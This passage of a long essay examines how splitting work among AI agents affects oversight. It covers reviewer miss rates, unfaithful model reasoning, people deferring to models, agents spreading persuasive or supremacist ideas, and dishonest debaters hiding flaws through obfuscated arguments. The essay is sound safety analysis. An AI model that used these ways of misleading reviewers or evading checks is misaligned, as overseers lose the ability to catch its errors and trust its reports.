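One of the study's best-supported findings was that teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models can do more alone than the strongest models tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so fewer tasks may now benefit from a team. This is a weaker objection when work is divided for safety. The clinic divides its work to make it easier to check, and might accept slightly worse results in return.

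### Sharing the context

One remedy is to show every worker the whole job and everything the others have done. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) advised developers to share this context and warned that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes code also chooses a style and a way to handle unusual cases, often without mentioning either. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) explains that sharing the full history is not enough if agents work at the same time, because they cannot see what the others are deciding. Cognition concluded that one agent with the full context should usually do the work.

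Cognition sells an agent that works this way, and its evidence was mostly its own experience. The CooperBench results are consistent with its advice, though the company has since qualified it. In April 2026, Yan wrote that teams of agents work if only one makes changes while the others search, advise or review. Cognition also uses a manager agent to divide larger jobs, though getting coherent results took considerable work. Yan still considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

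Sharing context with workers is the most direct way to keep them aware of a task's purpose. It also helps with conventions, since an import worker who had seen the conversion might have noticed that the times were local. It helps less with decisions that workers make at the same time, and it doesn't help when nobody has discovered the relevant fact.

It also removes the limit on information, and a reviewer who has to consider the whole job no longer has a small piece to judge. Cognition found that its reviewing agent worked best when it had not seen the coding agent's context. The reviewer found an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and about 58% of those bugs were severe. Yan thinks this is because a fresh reviewer questions what the first agent took for granted and has less text to distract it. He worries little about two copies of a model sharing biases because he assumes they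 are well trained. The evidence that even different models make correlated errors is a reason to worry more.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's views, and pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition under which a small error grows as it passes around a team:

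$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents remove errors, and $\rho(A)$ measures how densely the agents are connected. If ten agents all exchange messages with one another, $\rho(A)$ is 9. If they are connected in a line and exchange messages only with their neighbours, it is just under 2. With the same $\beta$, the fully connected team has to remove errors more than four times as fast as the line to keep the number of errors from growing.

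In the paper's experiments, errors also spread quickly when every message went through one central agent. This is consistent with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found, because their coordinator checked results before passing them on. A coordinator that only relays messages can spread one worker's mistake to everyone.

### Writing the interface down

A written interface passes on only the facts that another worker needs. If the clinic requires all times to include their offset from universal time, the conversion worker writes 09:00+01:00, and the import worker doesn't have to guess the offset. This works well for conventions and for decisions that somebody can foresee. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make promises their partners can check, such as the exact inputs and outputs of a piece of code. They also found that pairs of agents had merge conflicts in 29% of runs when the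 first message contained a plan, compared with 52% otherwise. This doesn't prove that planning reduced conflicts, because more careful agents may have been more likely to plan.

The orbiter shows that somebody also has to enforce the interface. A program can reject a file that doesn't state its units, but that check won't catch a file that states the wrong ones. A better check would simulate firing a thruster of known strength and compare the number in the file with the correct value.

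An interface can also include information about how reliable a result is. In another run of the forecasting experiment, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Requiring a note on the strength of the evidence might have made them more cautious.

Written interfaces weaken isolation less than shared context does. But two workers rely on each entry in an interface, so neither can change it alone, and the reviewer has to check each piece against both the interface and the piece's own instructions. An interface also contains only what its author thought of, and the purpose of a project is hard to express as a list of formats.

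### Testing the whole

The clinic could take twenty patients' letters, half from January and half from July, and compare them with what the booking desk shows. This would catch the shifted appointments even if nobody had thought about time zones, and it would also catch many mismatched decisions. For budgets and security, somebody has to check the total, because no single piece contains it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks on components can't replace checks on the system, since accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

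Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed review even though the reviewing agent had not properly checked it against the rules of chess. When they made the system that wrote such programs also check them against the overall goal, task success improved by 15.6%.

Testing the whole system sacrifices much of the benefit of dividing the work. Whoever runs the test needs access to all the parts, including any that the clinic had kept separate to protect patients. If the test fails, someone has to find which part caused the failure, which can be as hard as finding the faulty line that remained after 41 programmers had worked on the code in Ought's relay. The test also comes late, so the clinic should run it on a copy before the switch-over. The test won't show that the purpose of the work was lost if the person who wrote it misunderstood that purpose too.

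### Redrawing the division midway

None of these remedies is enough when a worker discovers that the plan is wrong. If a worker finds that one doctor's appointments are in a spreadsheet, the clinic needs a new subtask to export them, and the later steps have to wait for it. Changing how the task is divided is the main remedy for information that arrives late. It can also recover a purpose that was lost in the division, if a worker is free to ask why the task exists.

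This requires a way for workers to report things outside their task, and a planner with enough context to act on the report. Yan says Cognition's manager agents tended to give overly detailed orders, which caused trouble when the managers lacked context about the code. Such a manager may treat a worker's useful discovery as a departure from instructions.

It also makes every approval provisional. The IT worker was right to approve the export when the plan covered one database, but can no longer tell from the count of exported records whether the export is complete. The clinic could record the assumptions behind each approval, such as "all appointments are in the old database", and repeat only the reviews whose assumptions no longer hold.

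Workers who can change the plan can also influence tasks that their limits were meant to keep them out of. A mistaken or malicious report could misdirect the whole project. The clinic can reduce this risk by letting any worker report a problem but allowing only a person to change how the work is divided. That person has to understand the whole move well enough to tell a real discovery from a false alarm.

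## How well people and models judge a piece of work

The estimate for the clinic group was based on the assumption that a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. Measured miss rates are often much higher, and they depend heavily on how much of the surrounding job the reviewer can see. Reviewers also reject good work. That is usually the safer error, but a reviewer who rejected everything would protect the clinic fully while preventing it from moving any records.

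### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people can judge one part of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. At depth one, the argument was a set of quotations from the review. At depth two, the quotations supported several smaller claims, which supported the main one. A second expert, who had also read the review, could answer each step with opposing quotations.

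The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step at a time. Some had to estimate how likely the main claim was, assuming the smaller claims were true. Others saw one smaller claim and its quotations. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, and at least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if every step passed, though there are other ways to combine uncertain judgements.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
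|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| A depth-one argument | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| A depth-two argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. The judges' precision of 91% looks good for a safety check, but they rejected more than half of the true claims. A rule that rejected every claim would have been 51% accurate.

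Even these modest results are probably too favourable. Ought waited until it had seen the data to choose which of the several judgements on a step would count and how high that judgement had to be for the step to pass. It chose separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. For depth two, it used practically the lowest judgement on each step and passed the step if that judgement was above 23%. With the middle judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy would have been 55%, precision 60% and recall 25%.

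The results changed so sharply because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle and said the experiment did not show that depth two was better than depth one. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a depth-two argument. The experiment is decent evidence that people can spot some bad steps in isolation, but weak evidence of how many they would spot in real work.

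### What one piece leaves out

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who read only those quotations would reasonably think the activists were teenagers. But other parts of the review show that the reviewer meant immature adults, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate.

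The second expert could quote no more than 200 characters in reply, but the clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. In Ought's analysis, a claim like this is more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the full text. A judge who accepts it has reasoned correctly from the evidence provided, so a more careful judge would do no better. Only more context would help, and the judge lacked it because of how the task was divided. The reviewer who compared the clinic's new database with the converted file had the same problem, since both showed 9:00.

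In other cases the problem was visible but hard to notice. Under one of the looser settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those the judges had overlooked a part of the claim that had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. None established that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and the review was actually praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because no quotation from the review showed that anything was missing. Ought suggested letting experts object in their own words, but did not test this.

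Similarly, some true claims failed because no short quotation could convey the evidence for them. For example, a review can spend two paragraphs making a film sound innovative without ever saying so. Ought expected larger arguments to help with this.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A model's explanation of its work may not describe how it reached its answer, which is a further problem for reviewers. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether dividing the question would help. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One of their example questions was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

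In one version, the model reasoned step by step and then answered. In another, it wrote subquestions about Scooby-Doo's breed, the size of that breed and the size of a pouch. It answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then used those answers to choose a final answer. In an intermediate version, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context.

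Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so the researchers used three indirect measures.

| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
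| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If the model gives the same answer after someone deletes or corrupts its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The last measure tests for influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. The user's suggestion clearly affected the model's answers, but the researchers never saw the model mention it in its reasoning. Answering subquestions in fresh contexts helped because the model couldn't see the suggestion there. Limiting a worker's information can therefore make its work easier to judge, as well as preventing leaks.

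Accuracy was about four percentage points lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of the loss may have come from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. A model that actually depends on its steps is also more likely to go wrong when one of them is wrong, so each step needs a more reliable review.

The models are now old, and later results vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research showing that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but that when they rely on a hint, they say so less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that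 a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. The clinic should therefore test the model it uses, for instance by planting a mistake in one of its steps to see whether the answer changes.

### How many defects code reviewers find

Code review provides the best measurements, because developers eventually find many of the bugs that reviewers missed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were accepted, and people found the other half later.

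AI reviewers then examined each change without being told that it contained a bug. The best one, Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best Claude model about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

People and Claude Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. People alone caught 50%, but this doesn't measure how good they are, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. The collection also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed, so all these rates are higher than they would be in practice.

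The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, which supports the idea that small pieces are easier to judge. But their odds of detecting a bug were also about 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the change itself. *CR-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that AI reviewers often missed defects that depended on code or conditions outside the change. Splitting work into smaller pieces therefore gives the reviewer less to read, but more of the possible flaws are not visible in the piece under review.

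This may be a serious problem for companies with large, specialised systems. Yang and colleagues tested the AI reviewers on another 800 changes from two company codebases, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the company bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46.1% in the open-source programs. In the open-source tests, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%, so they seldom failed because they looked in the wrong place.

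*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a harder test, with 90 changes written by AI agents that had all passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 of them were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort. The best combination of model and effort, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. The worst accepted 78% of the wrong changes.

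Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the wrong changes the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six changes that clearly broke a requirement. In 111 of the 290 mistaken approvals across all models and effort levels, the reviewer correctly described the defect in its comments but judged that it didn't matter. Clearer instructions might have changed that judgment, so whoever specified the task is responsible for part of a reviewer's miss rate.

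Instructions need reviewing too, and AI reviewers seem much worse at that. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the files in which developers tell coding agents how to behave. About 25% of the human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments, while AI reviewers commented far more often on formatting. Given the same files, three AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns people had raised. These figures count only matching concerns, so the AI reviewers' other comments may still have been useful. Ought's judges also overlooked missing evidence more often than any other flaw, so omissions seem hard for any reviewer to notice.

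### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses too much, the clinic could add another. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of flaws, and that their misses have correlation $r$. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. The share that both miss is

$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss 1% of flaws when $r=0$, 5.5% when $r=0.5$, and 10% when $r=1$. At $r=1$, the second reviewer catches no flaws that the first missed.

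Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and models were wrong on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for two models from different companies. If each reviewer misses 10% of flaws, these correlations imply that a person and a model would both miss about 4.7% of flaws, and two models would both miss 6.4%. With one reviewer, the clinic group had an 18% risk of at least one uncaught flaw. Adding a person to an AI reviewer would lower that risk to about 9%, while adding a second model would lower it to 12%. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the risk would be 2%.

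These estimates are rough, because answering a difficult question wrongly is different from missing a flaw in a piece of work. Still, the code reviews give a similar result. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and the much cheaper Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both models accepted 21 of the same wrong changes. If their errors were independent, that number would have been about 13, so the correlation is roughly 0.57.

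Having the same model review the work twice may help even less. When the researchers repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, every verdict stayed the same. Yang and colleagues pooled the comments from three separate reviews by one model, which raised its detection rate by two to five percentage points. Pooling reviews from three different models did no better. A person who forms an independent opinion seems to be the most useful second reviewer for an AI.

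### When people see the model's answer

Two studies from 2026 tried to combine the judgement of people and models, and both tested whether dividing the question would help. Xu and colleagues used 1,886 questions, about 420 people and GPT-5-mini. On the test questions where they compared the two, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between their answers was right 69.3% of the time, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the model's stated confidence did not identify which ones. On questions about deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

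The summary figure of zero improvement understates the harm done on deception by the version with subtasks, in which people answered only the subtasks the model was unsure about. In the detailed results, that version got every deception question wrong, while unaided people got every question right in one of the three deception sets and more than half right in another.

One of these questions was about a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. A reviewer could have approved ten perfect answers without ever considering whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The deception results come from fewer than 20 questions, but this example shows how splitting a task can leave out what the reviewer was supposed to check.

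The method also did badly on graduate-level science questions, with only one of twelve answers right, compared with half for unaided people. On some of these questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, so none went to a person, and the final answer was still wrong.

The study by Shi and colleagues, which shares several researchers with the first, tried to fix this. The model now had to state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered. The 3,957 questions were closer to real oversight tasks, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. The researchers collected answers from 416 people. The majority answer among unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect method for choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0%, but the rules the researchers tried were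 on average slightly worse than using whichever source was better.

Dividing the questions raised people's accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the improvement came entirely from questions that the assisting model, Gemini, answered correctly by itself. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In a second method, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

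Help that makes a reviewer agree with the agent more often can raise average accuracy while letting more of the agent's mistakes through. That is a bad result for a safety check, because the clinic has a reviewer to catch those mistakes. When people judged detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with subtasks and to 81.2% with suggested answers. The researchers did not assign people to the methods at random, so some of these differences may have other causes. They also used a different model for each method, so it is hard to say whether subtasks are better than suggestions.

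The most likely explanation is that people deferred to the model. On a set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly read its answers instead of working out their own. In the earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Anthropic's testers, who let most dangerous commands through, may have approved them for similar reasons.

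Expertise may not be enough to prevent this. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. With these reviews, the developers noticed a greater number of minor problems, but they found no additional serious ones and finished no sooner.

AI reviewers also defer to descriptions of the work they review. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but all the models approved the faulty line. This is a particular danger when one agent reviews another's work, because the first agent usually writes the description too.

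Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also point to earlier work in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. The clinic could do both with little extra work. The IT worker would compare a sample of converted dates with patients' letters before opening the agent's report that everything had gone well.

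### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Sometimes no single reviewer knows enough to judge an answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each specialist a narrower question. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. They note that their method divides the judging according to what each person knows, rather than dividing the task.

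Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, each belonging to a different medical field. For every question, the organisers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out. A model that is right 70% of the time never picks a ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has a one-in-three chance of having picked the option that the specialist rejected. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of such questions. The calculation also works in reverse. If there are $K$ options and the model avoids the ruled-out one on a share $q$ of questions, its estimated accuracy is

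$$(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

With four options and $q=90\%$, this gives 70%, although nobody ever supplied a correct answer.

Each rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of $n$ correct answers when the model's true accuracy is $A$, it needs

$$\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

For the medical example, this is just under four times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many, which would take a lot of specialists' time.

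In one experiment, a model classified medical abstracts by type of disease. The standard method estimated its accuracy at 70.4%, and Yin and colleagues estimated it at 68.8% using only rejections. They also used rejections to guide the automatic design of AI agents, which then did better than agents designed by hand. However, the researchers generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether specialists can reliably rule out wrong answers.

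The method is better suited to measuring a model's accuracy than to approving its work. If a model diagnoses kidney disease, a cardiologist who rules out heart disease has not confirmed that diagnosis. The accuracy estimate is also an average across cases, so it can't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right.

Yin and colleagues suggest that specialists could also help find software faults, with each engineer saying whether a bug comes from their own component. The clinic could try this with its vanishing bookings by asking the people responsible for the website, the database and the booking desk. Their answers would narrow the search if the fault lay in one of those parts. But if it lay in how two parts interact, everyone could truthfully rule out their own part, as the workers who converted and imported the 9:00 appointment could have.

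## Whether approved parts make a safe whole

The fourth premise is that if the clinic's reviewers never miss a flaw in the work in front of them, the parts they approve will produce a safe result when combined. A dependency that falls between two subtasks can prevent this, but other problems would remain even if every interface were complete. One of the oldest is that a system's workers can all mean well without understanding what they are doing together.

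### Good workers in a system that none of them understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, raised this problem in a 2018 discussion with Paul Christiano about iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a team made up of a person and copies of the model. Christiano hoped that a team of *aligned* workers, which try to do what people want, could become far more capable and stay aligned. Yudkowsky replied that a system doesn't automatically inherit the good intentions of its parts, so the plan needed some further assumption.

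Yudkowsky's analogy was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules for arranging the symbols. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle used the story to argue that running a program is not the same as understanding. Yudkowsky was interested in what the person can control. If the messages are restaurant orders, the person's taste in food doesn't affect them.

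Christiano had described a system of people who each work for one day and pass questions along, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky thought that good intentions could affect only what a worker understands. If workers who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, somehow designed an AI system with a method that depends on calculus, each might refuse a step that looked wrong. But none could tell whether the method served a good purpose, because none would know what it does.

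The clinic could have this problem even without advanced mathematics. Suppose a hundred workers each write one line of a formula that ranks patients on a waiting list, and every line does what its instructions require. Together, the lines might still push patients who miss appointments to the back, including those who were too ill to come. None of the workers would have intended that result or been able to see it from one line.

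Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it comes from specific *optimisation pressures*, processes that search for whatever scores well, such as training that rewards an agent for going a month without complaints. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation pressure, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that if aligned workers together carried out a harmful optimisation anyway, it would be "back to square one".

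They therefore disagreed about whether a system can become much more capable without such a pressure. Yudkowsky expected that a system far smarter than its workers would learn to manipulate them if it was searching for their approval. Christiano thought the question was mostly how well people can divide up hard thinking, and hoped to settle it with simple experiments. He later stressed that removing the pressures was a goal he did not claim to have achieved.

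Christiano's reply is reasonable, but it makes the fourth premise much harder to satisfy. A reviewer who approves every piece has not checked how the system selects and combines them. His first step is also doubtful for current agents, since developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which applies strong optimisation pressure.

Yudkowsky added that it is much easier to check that work does what somebody asked for than that it does nothing else. You can run a program to see whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to rule out that it also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Christiano didn't think that was plausible. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer could inspect a weaker model's reasoning, which he called a hard problem. Limiting permissions partly solves the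 problem, since an import program without network access can't send patients' addresses to a stranger.

### Which messages reach the top

Optimisation pressure can also arise without anyone intending it. Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages in a large tree of workers is an example. Suppose the person at the top has ten helpers, each helper has ten more, and so on for six layers, so the bottom layer has a million workers, who each send one message. Each person in between passes on one ordinary message in ten, but 90% of the messages that seem urgent. If one bottom worker in 100,000 sends a false message that seems urgent, about six of those messages will reach the top, along with about ten ordinary ones. In this invented example, repeated selection turns a very rare error into more than a third of the messages that reach the top.

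Workers in this tree of tasks can mislead others without lying. Wentworth pointed out that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, often without meaning to, which makes those answers more convincing. A worker who plausibly blames a failed prediction on someone else's subtask will also be believed more often. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about such a system if it could run experiments, which can expose a false claim however persuasive it is. Christiano listed this kind of selection for persuasive answers among the pressures he was still struggling with, though he saw plausible ways to deal with it.

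Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested something close to this with AI agents. They looked for ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, using a process much like natural selection in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of instructions and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They then gave the instructions to one of a team of six agents working on a shared coding project. In one run, an agent instructed to promote whale welfare persuaded the others to start a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

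Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. An ideology of AI supremacy took hold in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash and two open models, but not in those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could contact only one colleague, who had to pass the message on to everyone else. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

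These results are somewhat reassuring about Wentworth's tree, where a message from the bottom has to pass through many such steps. But the researchers warned agents about an obvious kind of message, an attempt to persuade them to adopt a cause. An overconfident answer to an ordinary question would look much less suspicious.

### What a narrow view hides

To protect workers from persuasive messages, Christiano considered showing each of them only a small part of any text, so that no worker would see enough of a malicious message to be corrupted by it. A critic objected that the system as a whole could still be vulnerable, and compared this to an attack in which hackers who can't add code to a program string together fragments of its existing code.

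William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, added that limiting what each worker sees may also make it harder for the system to notice a malicious message. Suppose the clinic receives a fake invoice from somebody posing as its usual supplier. One worker reads the supplier's name, another the amount and a third the bank account number. No worker sees the letter pleading for urgent payment, so none can be talked into paying, but this also keeps them from noticing that a familiar supplier has suddenly changed banks and is in a hurry.

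*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. Harmless-looking requests can likewise add up to a harmful result, so someone has to review the whole. For teams of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the complete system for many rounds in a controlled environment, because failures that arise from interaction often take time to develop. A test of single questions and answers would usually miss them.

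The clinic could let one trusted reviewer see the whole invoice while everyone else sees only part of it. That reviewer would be the obvious target for a persuasive message, so it makes sense not to let the reviewer send payments.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even if a reviewer can see the whole, it may be too long to check. In *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposing answers in front of a human judge, who doesn't read the full argument. One model might claim that a large program works, and the other might say that one function gives a wrong result. They argue about that function, then about a piece of outside code it relies on, and finally about which version of that code the company has installed, which is all the judge has to look up.

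Debate works if the honest debater can find the faulty step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as answering evasively or using a word in two senses. They could not stop *obfuscated arguments*, where both debaters know the argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

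A raffle with 1,000 tickets and one prize shows why such arguments are difficult to judge. A reviewer who considered each ticket separately would be right to give the claim "this ticket will lose" a 99.9% probability every time. But the combined claim that no ticket will win would be false.

Barnes and Christiano showed with formal logic how a dishonest debater can create this situation. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

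1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false statement $F$ by claiming that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. If $A$ is false, the first claim is wrong, and logicians count the second as true. If $A$ is true, the second claim is wrong because $F$ is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend both claims in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them. After $d$ rounds there are $2^d$ claims, each with a $1/2^d$ chance of being the wrong one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the error.

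A dishonest debater can make a similar argument about a large number called RSA-2048. A quick mathematical test shows that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is so hard that encryption systems rely on the difficulty. The dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument because it looks different from an honest one.

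Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long and easy to doubt. Two that they published already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

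An experienced physicist may sense that an approach is wrong because similar ones have gone badly before. That feeling can be reliable, but it is hard to break into steps that a judge without such experience could check. A dishonest debater can also claim that any honest argument must contain a mistake, without saying where. A judge who rejects every argument on that basis will reject many true conclusions.

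Iterated amplification has the same problem when a division includes subquestions that the model can't answer. At the top level, a good division and a bad one may look alike unless someone works through the whole tree of subquestions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not change the conclusion. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

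### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers a question and argues for the answer. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely the parts of the argument are to be true. A simplified version works like this:

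1. The prover divides its argument into a few claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two models repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains reward if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses reward if it is wrong. The amount grows with the size of the error, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Scoring compares the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier ones at each level, and the person's judgement decides the last level.

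Suppose the prover divides a false argument into four claims, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 75% is too low, it has a three-in-four chance of gaining 0.25 and a one-in-four chance of losing 0.75. Its average reward is

$$0.75\times0.25-0.25\times0.75=0$$

The estimator can still consider the whole argument false because it believes one of the four claims is wrong. It only has to express reasonable doubt about which one.

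Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved two things about the full version. First, if an honest prover's argument has $d$ levels and meets certain conditions, the prover can earn an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, no matter how much computing power the estimator has. The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is.

The second result limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average reward at or below

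$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

The term $\eta$ is a small margin that shrinks if the estimator uses more computation. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore average little more than 60% of the reward guaranteed to an always honest prover. Training both models to maximise their rewards should then favour correct answers.

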